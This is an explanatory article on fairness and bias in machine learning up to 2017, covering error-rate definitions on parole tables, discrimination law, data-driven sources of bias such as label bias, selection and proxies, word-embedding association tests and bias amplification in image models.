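# Fairness and bias in machine learning: definitions, sources of bias and mitigation methods up to 2017

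## Predictions about people, and how their errors are counted

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether computer models' predictions about people put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage, how to measure that disadvantage, and how to reduce it. Most of these predictions are used in routine administrative decisions, such as when a bank considers whether a borrower will repay or a parole board considers whether a prisoner will be arrested again if released. Insurers and lenders have used statistics to answer such questions for decades, but researchers in data mining did not begin to study systematically how a model built from records might discriminate until around 2008. Over the following decade, researchers proposed more than a dozen formal definitions of a fair prediction. A public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts consult, brought the subject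 newspaper coverage.

A model can discriminate even if nobody intends it to. Žliobaitė (2015) explained in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* that most learning methods assume past data are correct and represent the population well. Both assumptions are often false, and a model can then learn a discriminatory rule, which an institution applies more consistently, and to more people, than a prejudiced employee could.

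### From past cases to a decision

A model of this kind is built from a file of past cases. For each former prisoner, the file lists features, such as age and number of earlier convictions, and whether the police arrested the person again after release. X denotes the features and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 for a rearrest and Y = 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm uses the file to produce the model, a rule that takes a new person's features and returns a score R, usually between 0 and 1. Žliobaitė distinguishes the algorithm from the model because only the model is used to make decisions about people, so that is where to look for discrimination.

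In a simple version, the algorithm picks R so that the squared error (Y − R)², averaged over the file, is as small as possible. Suppose 100 past parolees look identical on paper and 30 of them went back to custody. A single score for all of them is off by 1 − R in 30 cases and by R in 70, and the average squared error is smallest at R = 0.30. In general, the best possible score under this measure is the expected outcome given everything on file, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes (Hardt 2017, *Intro to observational fairness criteria*, a Berkeley lecture). Real files rarely contain 100 identical people, so practical methods fit a formula or a collection of decision trees across similar people. A score of 0.30 therefore describes how often similar people went back to custody, and doesn't settle whether the next such person will.

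A board must either release a person or hold them, so somebody has to choose a threshold t. The prediction, written Ŷ, is 1 when R exceeds t and 0 otherwise. Suppose that holding someone who would have stayed out of trouble has a loss of c₁, and releasing someone who then fails has a loss of c₂. For a person with score R, the average loss is (1 − R)c₁ if the board predicts failure and Rc₂ if it predicts success, so predicting failure is better whenever R is above c₁/(c₁ + c₂). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5. A board that thinks a mistaken release is three times as bad as a needless detention should set it at 0.25, and then the person with the score of 0.30, who would be released at a threshold of 0.5, stays in prison.

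The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions should not unfairly depend. It divides people into groups, and a group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. This set-up is, as Hardt called it, "a fragile abstraction", because X contains measurement errors, A may be missing or misreported, and Y is often a poor stand-in for the thing of interest (an arrest is not the same as a crime). Notation also varies between authors. Hardt writes C for the prediction, and Žliobaitė writes s for the protected attribute.

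### The parole tables

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses an invented example of two groups of parolees, 1,000 women and 1,500 men. A "positive" in this example is a failure on parole, meaning a new arrest, because the risk assessment is meant to predict failure. As with a medical test, "positive" does not mean good. In lending, the positive is usually repayment, so it helps to check which outcome an author calls positive. Berk and colleagues give base rates for success (.50 and .33), while the table below gives them for failure.

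A confusion table sorts the members of a group by what happened and by what the model predicted.

| | Model predicts failure (Ŷ = 1) | Model predicts success (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who failed (Y = 1) | 300 true positives | 200 false negatives | 500 |
| Women who succeeded (Y = 0) | 200 false positives | 300 true negatives | 500 |
| Men who failed (Y = 1) | 600 true positives | 400 false negatives | 1,000 |
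| Men who succeeded (Y = 0) | 200 false positives | 300 true negatives | 500 |

The two kinds of mistake hurt different people. If a parole board acts on the predictions, a false positive means that it needlessly keeps someone in prison, which harms the prisoner and their family. A false negative means that it releases someone who is later arrested again, possibly after harming a new victim. Every rate in the next table is calculated from the same four counts: true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN).

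| Rate | In words | Formula | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group who failed | (TP + FN) / all | 50% | 67% |
| Predicted positive rate | Share for whom the model predicts failure | (TP + FP) / all | 50% | 53% |
| True positive rate | Of those who failed, the share the model caught | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | Of those who failed, the share it missed | FN / (TP + FN) | 40% | 40% |
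| False positive rate | Of those who succeeded, the share it wrongly flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 40% | 40% |
| True negative rate | Of those who succeeded, the share it cleared | TN / (FP + TN) | 60% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | Of predictions of failure, the share that came true | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 75% |
| Negative predictive value | Of predictions of success, the share that came true | TN / (TN + FN) | 60% | 43% |
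| Overall accuracy | Share of all predictions that came true | (TP + TN) / all | 60% | 60% |
| Error ratio | False negatives for each false positive | FN / FP | 1 | 2 |

Berk and colleagues made the men's table by doubling the top row of the women's and leaving the bottom row alone, and this explains the pattern. A rate worked out along a row, such as the true positive rate, survives the doubling untouched, because its numerator and denominator grow together. A rate worked out down a column mixes a doubled count with an undoubled one, so it has to move. (Overall accuracy stays put only because the model happens to be right 60% of the time in both rows.)

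Rows and columns also matter to different people. A prisoner who will stay out of trouble has an interest in the false positive rate, the chance that the model flags such a person anyway. A board member sees the predictions but cannot yet know who will fail, and so has to use the columns, which show how often people predicted to succeed actually do. Berk and colleagues therefore call the column errors "conditional use error" and the row errors "conditional procedure error".

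A prediction of success for a man is wrong more often than right, but it is still informative, because 43% of the men predicted to succeed do so, compared with 33% of all the men. Overall accuracy can make an uninformative rule look good. Predicting failure for every man, without using any features, would be right for 1,000 of the 1,500 (67%), which is more accurate than the model. Berk and colleagues read the men's two false negatives per false positive as an implied judgment that a needless detention is twice as bad as a mistaken release. In this example, though, nobody made such a judgment, and the ratio arises because more men fail and the model misses the same share of them.

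The paper also contains a "tuned" table for the men, with 800 true positives, 200 false negatives and the bottom row unchanged. The false negative rate falls to 20%, predictions of failure are now correct 80% of the time and predictions of success 60%, and the two kinds of error are again equal, at 200 each. The example is rather generous because it assumes that lowering the threshold catches 200 more failures without misclassifying any more of the men who would succeed, which would ordinarily happen to some of them.

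With real data, errors should be counted on people whose records the algorithm did not train on. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data, which makes its error rates lower on that data than on new cases.

### Bias, and the law of discrimination

The word "bias" has a statistical and a moral sense. To a statistician, an estimate is biased when it is too high or too low on average. Berk and colleagues use the word that way when they warn that a fitted model is almost certainly a biased estimate of the true relation between features and outcome. Stoyanovich's lecture slides, *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe statistical bias as a model's failure to summarise the data correctly and societal bias as the data's failure to represent the world correctly. Suppose the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. A model that forecast arrests perfectly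 would have no statistical bias, but its forecasts would carry the unequal policing into parole decisions. Here, "bias" without the word "statistical" has the moral sense of a systematic and unjustified disadvantage to a group.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from American discrimination law. One of that law's two main doctrines, disparate treatment, covers intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Employers seldom announce their intent, so courts often proceed in stages. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes these stages. First, a rejected candidate from a protected group must show that she was qualified and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for rejecting her. Finally, the candidate must prove that this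 reason is a pretext.

A rule has disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but harms one group disproportionately without justification, whether or not the harm was intended. Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, recount the landmark case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which an employer required a high-school diploma for unskilled work and so shut out most black applicants. A requirement with a disproportionate effect can be lawful if it is justified, as when a haulage firm requires a truck-driving licence even though fewer women hold one. European lawyers draw much the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Xiang and Raji (2019) argued that definitions in machine learning often rest on misunderstandings of the legal concepts they are named after. Whether a model satisfies a formula called "disparate impact"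 does not settle whether it is lawful.

### What the reviews of the period counted

Several reviews tried to organize the subject between 2013 and 2017, but their lists of measures overlap less than one might expect. They differ most fundamentally on whether to trust the recorded outcome Y.

Romei and Ruggieri hardly use it. Their survey covers fifty years of work in economics, law and statistics, with a late chapter on data mining, and most of it is about human decision makers: employers, lenders, people choosing juries. They sort the studies by whether researchers obtained the data by observation, quasi-experiment or experiment. Their basic tool is a two-by-two table of group against benefit (granted or denied). The table doesn't record what the person went on to do, so it can't show errors, but one can use it to compare denial rates. If the parole board follows the model, it denies release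 to 53.3% of the men and 50% of the women. That is a difference of 3.3 percentage points, a ratio of 1.07 between the denial rates, and a ratio of 0.93 between the release rates.

The choice among such measures can change how large a disparity appears. If two groups have denial rates of 2% and 1%, the ratio of their denial rates is 2, but the ratio of their grant rates is 0.99. Romei and Ruggieri report that British legislation mentions the difference between the rates, that the EU's Court of Justice has leaned towards the ratio of denial rates, and that American courts mainly use the ratio of grant rates, to which regulators apply a four-fifths rule of thumb.

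Žliobaitė's survey, which appeared in revised form in 2017, covers models and also mostly compares rates of decisions. It describes four families of measures: statistical tests for whether a gap exists, absolute measures of its size, conditional measures of the part that legitimate factors such as education leave unexplained, and structural measures of how many individuals it affects. Žliobaitė tested the absolute measures on artificial data with a known amount of discrimination and favoured the "normalized difference", which is the gap in rates divided by the largest gap possible given the group sizes and the overall approval rate. Suppose 90 of a bank's 100 applicants belong to the protected group and the bank refuses ten people, all from that group. The approval rates are 100% and 89%, a gap of 11 points. This is the largest gap that ten refusals could produce against the protected group,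 so the normalized difference is 1, its maximum.

One measure in Žliobaitė's survey compares predictions with recorded outcomes. Žliobaitė warned that if the recorded outcomes are themselves discriminatory, a model that reproduces them exactly makes no errors and so appears fair by this measure.

Berk and colleagues, writing two years later about criminal justice, based their definitions of fairness on prediction errors, counted against recorded outcomes. They list six kinds of fairness. Five require a quantity from the confusion table to match across groups: overall accuracy, the share with each prediction ("statistical parity"), the row rates, the column rates, and the ratio of false negatives to false positives. The sixth, "total fairness", requires all five together, which they say nobody can achieve in practice. They set aside the idea that similar people should receive similar predictions,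 arguing that similarity depends on the units used to measure people.

Gajane (2017), in *On formalizing fairness in prediction with machine learning*, kept that idea in. His survey sorts definitions by two questions: whether fairness means parity between people or satisfying their preferences, and whether it applies to treatment or to impact. He then matches each definition with a theory of distributive justice and with the objections that social scientists have raised against it. Readers who move between these papers should watch the word "treatment". For Gajane, parity of treatment means that the model does not explicitly use the protected attribute; for Berk and colleagues, "treatment equality" is the matching of error ratios; and neither is what a court means by disparate treatment. (Gajane's letter A, to add to the confusion, stands for the set of outcomes.)

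By the end of 2017, a list of statistical definitions no longer seemed enough. Barocas and Hardt (2017), in *NIPS 2017 Tutorial on Fairness in Machine Learning*, presented on 4 December at the field's largest conference, devoted only a third of their material to statistics. They devoted the rest to causality, which concerns why a group difference arises, and measurement, which concerns whether X and Y record what they are supposed to record. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, later reduced the long lists of statistical definitions to essentially three. In the confusion table, these concern the share of people with each prediction, the row rates and the column rates. They added that satisfying any one of the three still permits blatantly unfair solutions.

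## Bias that comes from the data

An algorithm trained on past cases also learns the flaws in the data. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) lists three such flaws: incorrect records, unrepresentative samples, and incomplete records that lack a relevant feature. The usual training objective corrects none of them, because it rewards accuracy over the whole dataset regardless of which group the remaining errors affect.

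*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), a law-review article finalised in 2016, examines how an employer with no wish to discriminate could still end up with a discriminatory model. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) summarises the answer for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law. It describes how discrimination can enter at each stage of building a model: the choice of what to predict, the labels (the recorded values of Y), the sample of people, the level of detail in the features, and features that stand in for group membership.

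### Choosing what to predict

An employer who wants to use an algorithm to find good employees first has to define "good" as something measurable, such as high sales, a long stay with the firm or a supervisor's high rating. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each choice can favour different groups. Barocas and Selbst therefore argue that the employer has to consider the effect on protected groups when choosing the definition, before training begins.

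The best-documented case came later. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a score that American health systems used to pick patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for the sickest patients, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Historically, less had been spent on the care of black patients than on that of white patients with the same needs. Black patients were therefore sicker on average than white patients with the same score, according to the summary in *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024).

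Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient and $800 on each illness of a black patient, and admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $4,000. A white patient then qualifies with four illnesses, but a black patient needs five. The model can produce this result even if it predicts cost perfectly for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the real score predicted cost about equally well for the two groups. They estimated that removing the disparity in health would raise the share of automatically selected patients who are black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

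Favier and colleagues call this label bias, meaning a systematic error in the recorded outcome that differs by group. In Barocas and Selbst's scheme, it would fall under the choice of target. Both descriptions fit, but the second points to the remedy, which is to predict a measure of health instead. The bills were correct, so checking them again would not have helped.

### Labels that record past prejudice

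Sometimes the target is the right one and the records of it are wrong. Suppose 60% of the applicants with a certain set of features would make good employees, whether they are men or women. (A positive here is a favourable outcome.) Past managers recorded every good man correctly but marked down a third of the good women as failures. The file then shows a success rate of 60% for the men and 40% for the women. Favier and colleagues write the general relation as follows, for people in one group with the same features:

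recorded rate = (true rate × share of real positives recorded correctly) + ((1 − true rate) × share of real negatives recorded as positives)

For the women this is 0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4. The algorithm learns only from the recorded outcomes, so the best score it can find for these women is 0.40. More records would make this estimate more precise. Testing the score on new records from the same managers would also confirm it, because the test data contain the same error as the training data.

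An early real-world case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes how a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to do the first sorting of applications. He wanted to save work and remove inconsistencies between the people doing the sorting. He studied how the staff chose candidates and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

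The panel had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, so the program did too. The application form had no question about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of sex or racial origin. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of discrimination. Hansard's *St Georges Medical School* (1988), the record of a parliamentary answer, adds that the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures.

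A person wrote this program by hand, so it isn't machine learning in the modern sense. But a learning algorithm also adjusts a formula until it matches past decisions, and this program went wrong in the same way. The high correlation that made it look ready for use partly measured how well it copied the panel's prejudice. Lowry and Macpherson point out that the program introduced no new bias. But it made the existing bias harder to notice, because many of the staff didn't know what the program contained.

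### Samples with people missing

Even with correct labels, a dataset can contain too few people from some group for a model to learn much about them. Barocas and Selbst write that an employer's records may have this problem because the firm turned such people away in the past, recruited elsewhere, or relied on data from technology that some communities use less.

A group's small size does the most harm when the signs of success differ between groups. Suppose a firm has 900 younger and 100 older employees, and half of each group holds a certain certificate. Among the younger employees, 70% of certificate holders do well and 30% of the others do. Among the older ones, these rates are reversed. A model that predicts success only for certificate holders is right about 70% of the younger employees and 30% of the older ones, or 66% overall. The opposite rule would be right 34% of the time. An algorithm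 that has to pick one of these rules picks the first, and its predictions for older employees are worse than a coin toss. If one in ten workers is older in reality, even a perfectly representative sample gives this result.

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) looked for this problem in ImageNet and Open Images, two public collections of labelled photographs used to train many image classifiers. They traced the country of origin of as many pictures as they could, including about 2 million of the 9 million in Open Images.

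| Share of the traced images | ImageNet | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45% | more than 32% |
| China | 1% | 1% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |

Six countries in North America and Europe accounted for 60% of the Open Images sample. To test whether this imbalance affected classifiers, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web images that matched particular labels and came from a community they identified with. They also used location data to gather images of people from 15 countries. They then ran both sets through two existing classifiers, one trained on Open Images and the other on ImageNet.

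The classifier trained on ImageNet was likely to label the Hyderabad bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour, and it labelled others as cloth, academic gowns or vestments. The classifier trained on Open Images recognised nearly all the American bridegrooms with high confidence, but its confidence in those from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. Some other categories showed little difference between countries. It is unclear what drove the predictions. The wrong labels were mostly for clothing, which suggests that the classifiers had learned what a bridegroom wears in America, but a check of which pixels influenced the predictions pointed to the faces. The gap may also be larger than the test measured, because the volunteers used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers and would tend to miss the pictures that are hardest to classify.

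The best-known later study of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three companies' software for telling men from women in photographs of faces. Two existing benchmarks consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the three products was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The companies had not published their training data, so the study is stronger evidence of unequal errors than of their cause. It also shows that a product can score well on a benchmark while failing on a group with few members in the test.

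### Outcomes that nobody observed

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It has no outcome for the applicants it refused, and it didn't refuse them at random. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It differs from label bias because every recorded outcome may be correct.

Favier and colleagues give a formula for how selection changes the odds of a good outcome, meaning the number of good outcomes for each bad one. Within a group, the odds in the file equal the true odds multiplied by the chance that a person with a good outcome gets into the file, divided by the chance that a person with a bad outcome does.

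Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and in each group 600 would repay. The bank knows the first group well, and approves 80% of those who would repay and 40% of those who would not. Its loan records for that group therefore contain 480 good loans and 160 bad ones, a repayment rate of 75%. The bank cannot tell good risks from bad in the second group, so it approves half of each, which adds 300 good loans and 200 bad ones, a rate of 60%. A model trained on these records learns that the second group is riskier, although the two groups are equally reliable and the difference comes from the bank's inability to judge applicants in the second group.

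The data can also make a group look safer than it is. If a prejudiced loan officer approves only the most impressive applicants from that group, those people will repay unusually often.

Bail data have a similar gap, because only released defendants can miss a court date. Police records do too, because they contain mainly the crimes that officers went looking for. Favier and colleagues suspect the same fault in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The administration's model rated people without Dutch nationality as higher risks. The model's data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people for the same conduct.

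When outcomes are recorded only for some people, collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, but the way an institution assigns decisions sometimes does. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used the fact that New York City assigns bail judges to cases almost at random. Some judges are much more lenient than others, but they all see similar defendants, so the outcomes of people whom only the lenient judges release give information about the people whom strict judges detain. They extrapolated from this to estimate misconduct rates for all defendants and correct the algorithm's inputs for racial differences among people who would behave the same way if released. The corrected algorithms removed the measured discrimination and also predicted misconduct more accurately, which shows that fairness and accuracy need not conflict when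 selection distorts the data.

### Coarse features and proxies

Features can disadvantage a group by containing too little information about it or too much. An employer who judges applicants by the reputation of their university has too little information. Reputation may be a poor measure of a person's skills, and members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities less often. Able applicants from those groups then look the same on paper as less able ones, and the employer rejects both.

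American mortgage lending was long an extreme case of bias from a coarse feature. In a practice known as redlining, lenders refused to lend in whole neighbourhoods, many of them black, regardless of an applicant's own finances. Racial prejudice shaped many of the boundaries. Judging applicants by neighbourhood also did harm of its own, because it didn't distinguish someone with a steady income from the neighbours.

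More detailed data can help with this. Barocas and Selbst report that some companies had used new sources of public data to find skilled people whom employers would overlook if they relied on conventional credentials, and that this had made employers' workforces more diverse. But they worry that employers, who get the credentials on a CV for free, may decide that finding out more about a small group of applicants isn't worth the money.

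A proxy is a feature from which the protected attribute can be partly or wholly inferred, so it gives a model too much information. Surname and place of birth were proxies at St George's. A model can also infer the attribute by combining features that are only weakly related to it. Suppose two groups are of equal size, and each of three unrelated features is present in 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. Any single feature identifies a person's group correctly 70% of the time. If someone has all three, the odds that they belong to the first group are (7/3)³, or nearly 13 to 1, a probability of 93%. Researchers call this a redundant encoding. The protected attribute is still in the data, spread over other columns, after somebody deletes the column that names it.

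Many proxies for group membership also help predict the outcome, which makes them harder to condemn than proxies that predict only group membership. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. American cities are racially segregated, so this distance can be closely related to race. Evolv decided not to use it, though other companies did. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must be related to race before it becomes suspect, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

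Barocas and Selbst argue that the law has similar difficulty with a model whose accuracy depends on existing inequality, although current doctrine can in theory deal with one that is inaccurate for some group. An employer can justify a disparate impact by showing that the practice is related to the job, and data mining is designed to find features that predict job performance. Barocas and Selbst worry less about employers who choose proxies to hide their prejudice, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that few employers would need to hide it.

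### Associations in ordinary text

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, so there is no column of labels to inspect. Many systems in use around 2017 relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers) computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Some of the resulting patterns are offensive. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which one set of embeddings related *man* to *computer programmer* as *woman* to *homemaker*. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove such patterns.

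*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) proposed a systematic measure, the word-embedding association test. It is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words, such as names with pleasant or unpleasant words. The new test replaces reaction time with the cosine similarity of two word vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

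The test uses two sets of target words, such as flower names and insect names, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each target word, take its average similarity to the pleasant words and subtract its average similarity to the unpleasant words. If *daisy* averages 0.30 and 0.10, its association is 0.20.
2. Average the associations of the flowers, subtract the average for the insects, and divide by the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words together. The result is the effect size, which cannot exceed 2.
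3. Shuffle the target words into two new sets of the same sizes, many times over, and count how often the difference between the sets is at least as large as the original one. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) describes this as a one-sided permutation test. A small share means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Caliskan and colleagues measured associations between words in embeddings trained on a large crawl of the web. Names of flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than names of insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. The effect was nearly as large (1.41) for European-American names compared with African-American names. Men's names were closer to words about careers and women's names to words about family (1.81). They also found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly the names of occupations were associated with women and the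 share of women in those occupations in the United States.

That last result complicates the others because the same method detects both a prejudice about names and an accurate fact about the labour market, and the number alone does not distinguish them. Even if embeddings merely describe reality, as some people conclude, a system that screens job applicants can do harm by using a true description of who holds which job now as a guide to who should be hired next.

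Later work has supported the finding about names but questioned the test's precision. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the test with much longer lists of attribute words and again found that European-American names were more strongly associated with pleasant words. It found no clear difference of this kind between men's and women's names. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes such studies for usually relying on short word lists and often having no neutral words for comparison. Without them, it is hard to know how large a difference to expect between two arbitrary lists.

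Unlike these tests, audits of large language models examine decisions about people. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with names assigned at random to signal the applicant's race and sex. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave black men lower ones. An and colleagues estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. The lower scores for black men are consistent with the associations in the embeddings, but the higher scores for women are not, since the embeddings linked men's names closely with careers. Companies train such models further after they have learned from text, and an audit of scores cannot separate the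 effects of the two stages. Stereotypes in the training text are therefore a reason to test a model's decisions, but they do not reliably predict the results.

### When the labels are wrong

An analyst can easily find a missing group by comparing the data with census figures, or a proxy if the data include the protected attribute. Wrong labels are much harder to find. Favier and colleagues use an invented data set of 63 men and 37 women, who might be employees whom a manager has rated as successes or failures.

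| Highest degree | Men rated a success | Women rated a success |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

For each degree, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. The ratings may be accurate, in which case these women performed less well than men with the same degree. Or the women may have performed equally well, and the manager rated a third of the successful women as failures. Both explanations would produce the same table, so more rows would make the percentages more precise but would not help decide between them.

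The data can rule out some explanations of bias. One such explanation is that men and women succeed equally often overall, and that the manager's mistakes depend only on a person's sex and true performance. No man with a bachelor's degree is rated a success and every man with a doctorate is, so under this explanation the manager made no mistakes about the men, and their true success rate is the recorded 45 in 63, or 71%. The largest correction that the table allows for the women gives a rate of 41%, so the two rates cannot be equal. Favier and colleagues also show that when an explanation of this type does fit the data, more than one pattern of mistakes is usually consistent with it, and only an assumption from outside the data can decide between them.

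Measures of fairness computed from the same file have the same weakness. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a feature that gives them an 80% chance of success and the rest have a 20% chance. Half of each group then succeeds. The file includes everyone in the first group, but only the failures and half the successes in the second. A model that gives every person their true probability will have an average score of 0.50 over the first group's records and 0.44 over the second's. An auditor would see a six-point gap and might order the firm to close it, which would make the model's correct probabilities wrong. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if selection has worked against one group and not the other, the true probabilities will normally fail a test of equal average scores on the selected data, even though the groups succeed equally often in the full population.

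Evidence from outside the training labels settled the real cases. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with medical records, and Arnold, Dobbie and Hull could use differences in leniency between judges. At St George's, two lecturers knew what the program did. The school's admission figures would have revealed little, because 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Lowry and Macpherson observed that such a percentage means little without the proportion among applicants, which nobody knew because the application form had no question about race. The commission recommended adding one.

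## Bias that comes from the model and its use

Accurate and representative records can still produce an unfair model, and a sound model can do harm once people start to use it. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *Bias in Computer Systems*, gave an early classification of such problems. Pre-existing bias enters a system from society, through institutions, customs or the designer's own attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine or the method. For example, if a travel agent's screen has room for only a few flights, their order affects which airlines sell tickets. Emergent bias appears only in use. Software that lists single-airline connections first may treat domestic airlines evenly, but it would disadvantage foreign airlines if they were added later.

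Danks and London's *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes five categories of bias. Training data bias comes from unrepresentative or prejudiced records. Focus bias concerns the information a model uses or ignores, as when a lender's model relies on a feature that the law forbids. Processing bias comes from the learning method itself. Transfer context bias arises when people use a model outside the setting its developers built it for. Interpretation bias arises when people misread the model's output.

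The two schemes divide the subject in much the same way. Training data bias overlaps with pre-existing bias, focus and processing bias are technical, and transfer and interpretation bias are emergent. In both schemes, some bias arises only when the system is used, so a test before release can miss it. However, Friedman and Nissenbaum reserve the word "bias" for systematic and unfair discrimination, while Danks and London use it for any departure from a standard. Danks and London also point out that a developer may accept a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

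The cause of bias can also matter in court. In *Disaggregating Code, Data, and Design in the Law of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Eboigbe (2026) argues that a discriminatory rule in the code falls under disparate treatment, a pattern learned from skewed data under disparate impact, and an untested design choice under a duty to investigate, which is still underdeveloped.

### One rule for two groups

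A single score can fit the majority well and a minority badly, like the firm's rule for its younger and older employees. Suppose a file lists 1,000 parolees with identical recorded features, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The police later arrest 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority. Every record is correct, and the groups appear in their true proportions. The single score that minimizes the average squared error is the overall arrest rate, 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, which is 4 percentage points too low for the majority and 36 too high for the minority.

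Each group's error equals the gap between the two rates (0.4) multiplied by the other group's share of the file. A group one-ninth the size of the other therefore has nine times the error. At a threshold of 0.5, the board detains everyone in the minority group, although 80% of them would not be arrested.

Weighting the two groups equally would move the score to 0.40, which is 20 points off for both. Reducing the error for both groups requires more information about each person, either the protected attribute or a proxy for it.

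### Exaggerated associations

A model that has to give a definite answer can exaggerate a pattern in its training data. Suppose two-thirds of the people cooking in a set of photographs are women, and half the photographs are too unclear to show the person's sex. The most accurate guess for every unclear photograph is "woman". A model that makes this guess and labels the clear photographs correctly will label 83% of the cooks as women.

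Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found a shift of about this size in a real model that named the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Women were about two-thirds of the people cooking in its training images and 84% in its predictions for new images. The data covered 212 activities in about 60,000 images. A second model named 66 kinds of object and the sex of the person shown.

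For each activity or object, Zhao and colleagues calculated the proportion of men among the men and women shown with it, first in the training labels and then in the predictions. They measured amplification as how far this proportion moved in the direction it already leaned. Amplification averaged 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects (one table in the paper has 0.032). Where the training data leaned at least 70% towards one sex, the averages rose to 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects. For example, men made up 88% of the people shown "tuning" in the training images and 100% in the predictions. But only 46% of the activities showed amplification, so the average combines large increases in bias for some activities with no change or a decrease for others.

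Their correction adjusts the predictions for a whole batch of pictures without changing the trained model. It is meant to keep men's share of each activity within five percentage points of their share in the training data. The program labels every picture as usual, then checks the shares. If an activity exceeds the limit, the program lowers the score of the over-represented combination, such as "woman" with "cooking", and labels the pictures again, for up to 100 rounds. The first labels to change are those that the model scored only slightly above the alternatives.

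On the test pictures, average amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects. Neither model lost more than 0.13 percentage points of performance. However, the number of activities outside the limit fell only from 149 to 102. The target was also the training data's own ratio, so a perfect correction would still have labelled two-thirds of the cooks as women.

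Later work on image generators suggests that a trained model's amplification of bias can vary with how it is used. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which make a picture by removing random noise step by step. They could raise or lower the bias without retraining by changing only the settings of this process, such as how much fresh noise to add along the way. They also cite work by Seshadri and colleagues, which found that much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion arose because testers typed short, gender-neutral prompts, whereas the training captions were detailed. Some amplification remained after accounting for this difference.

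### When predictions shape the next data

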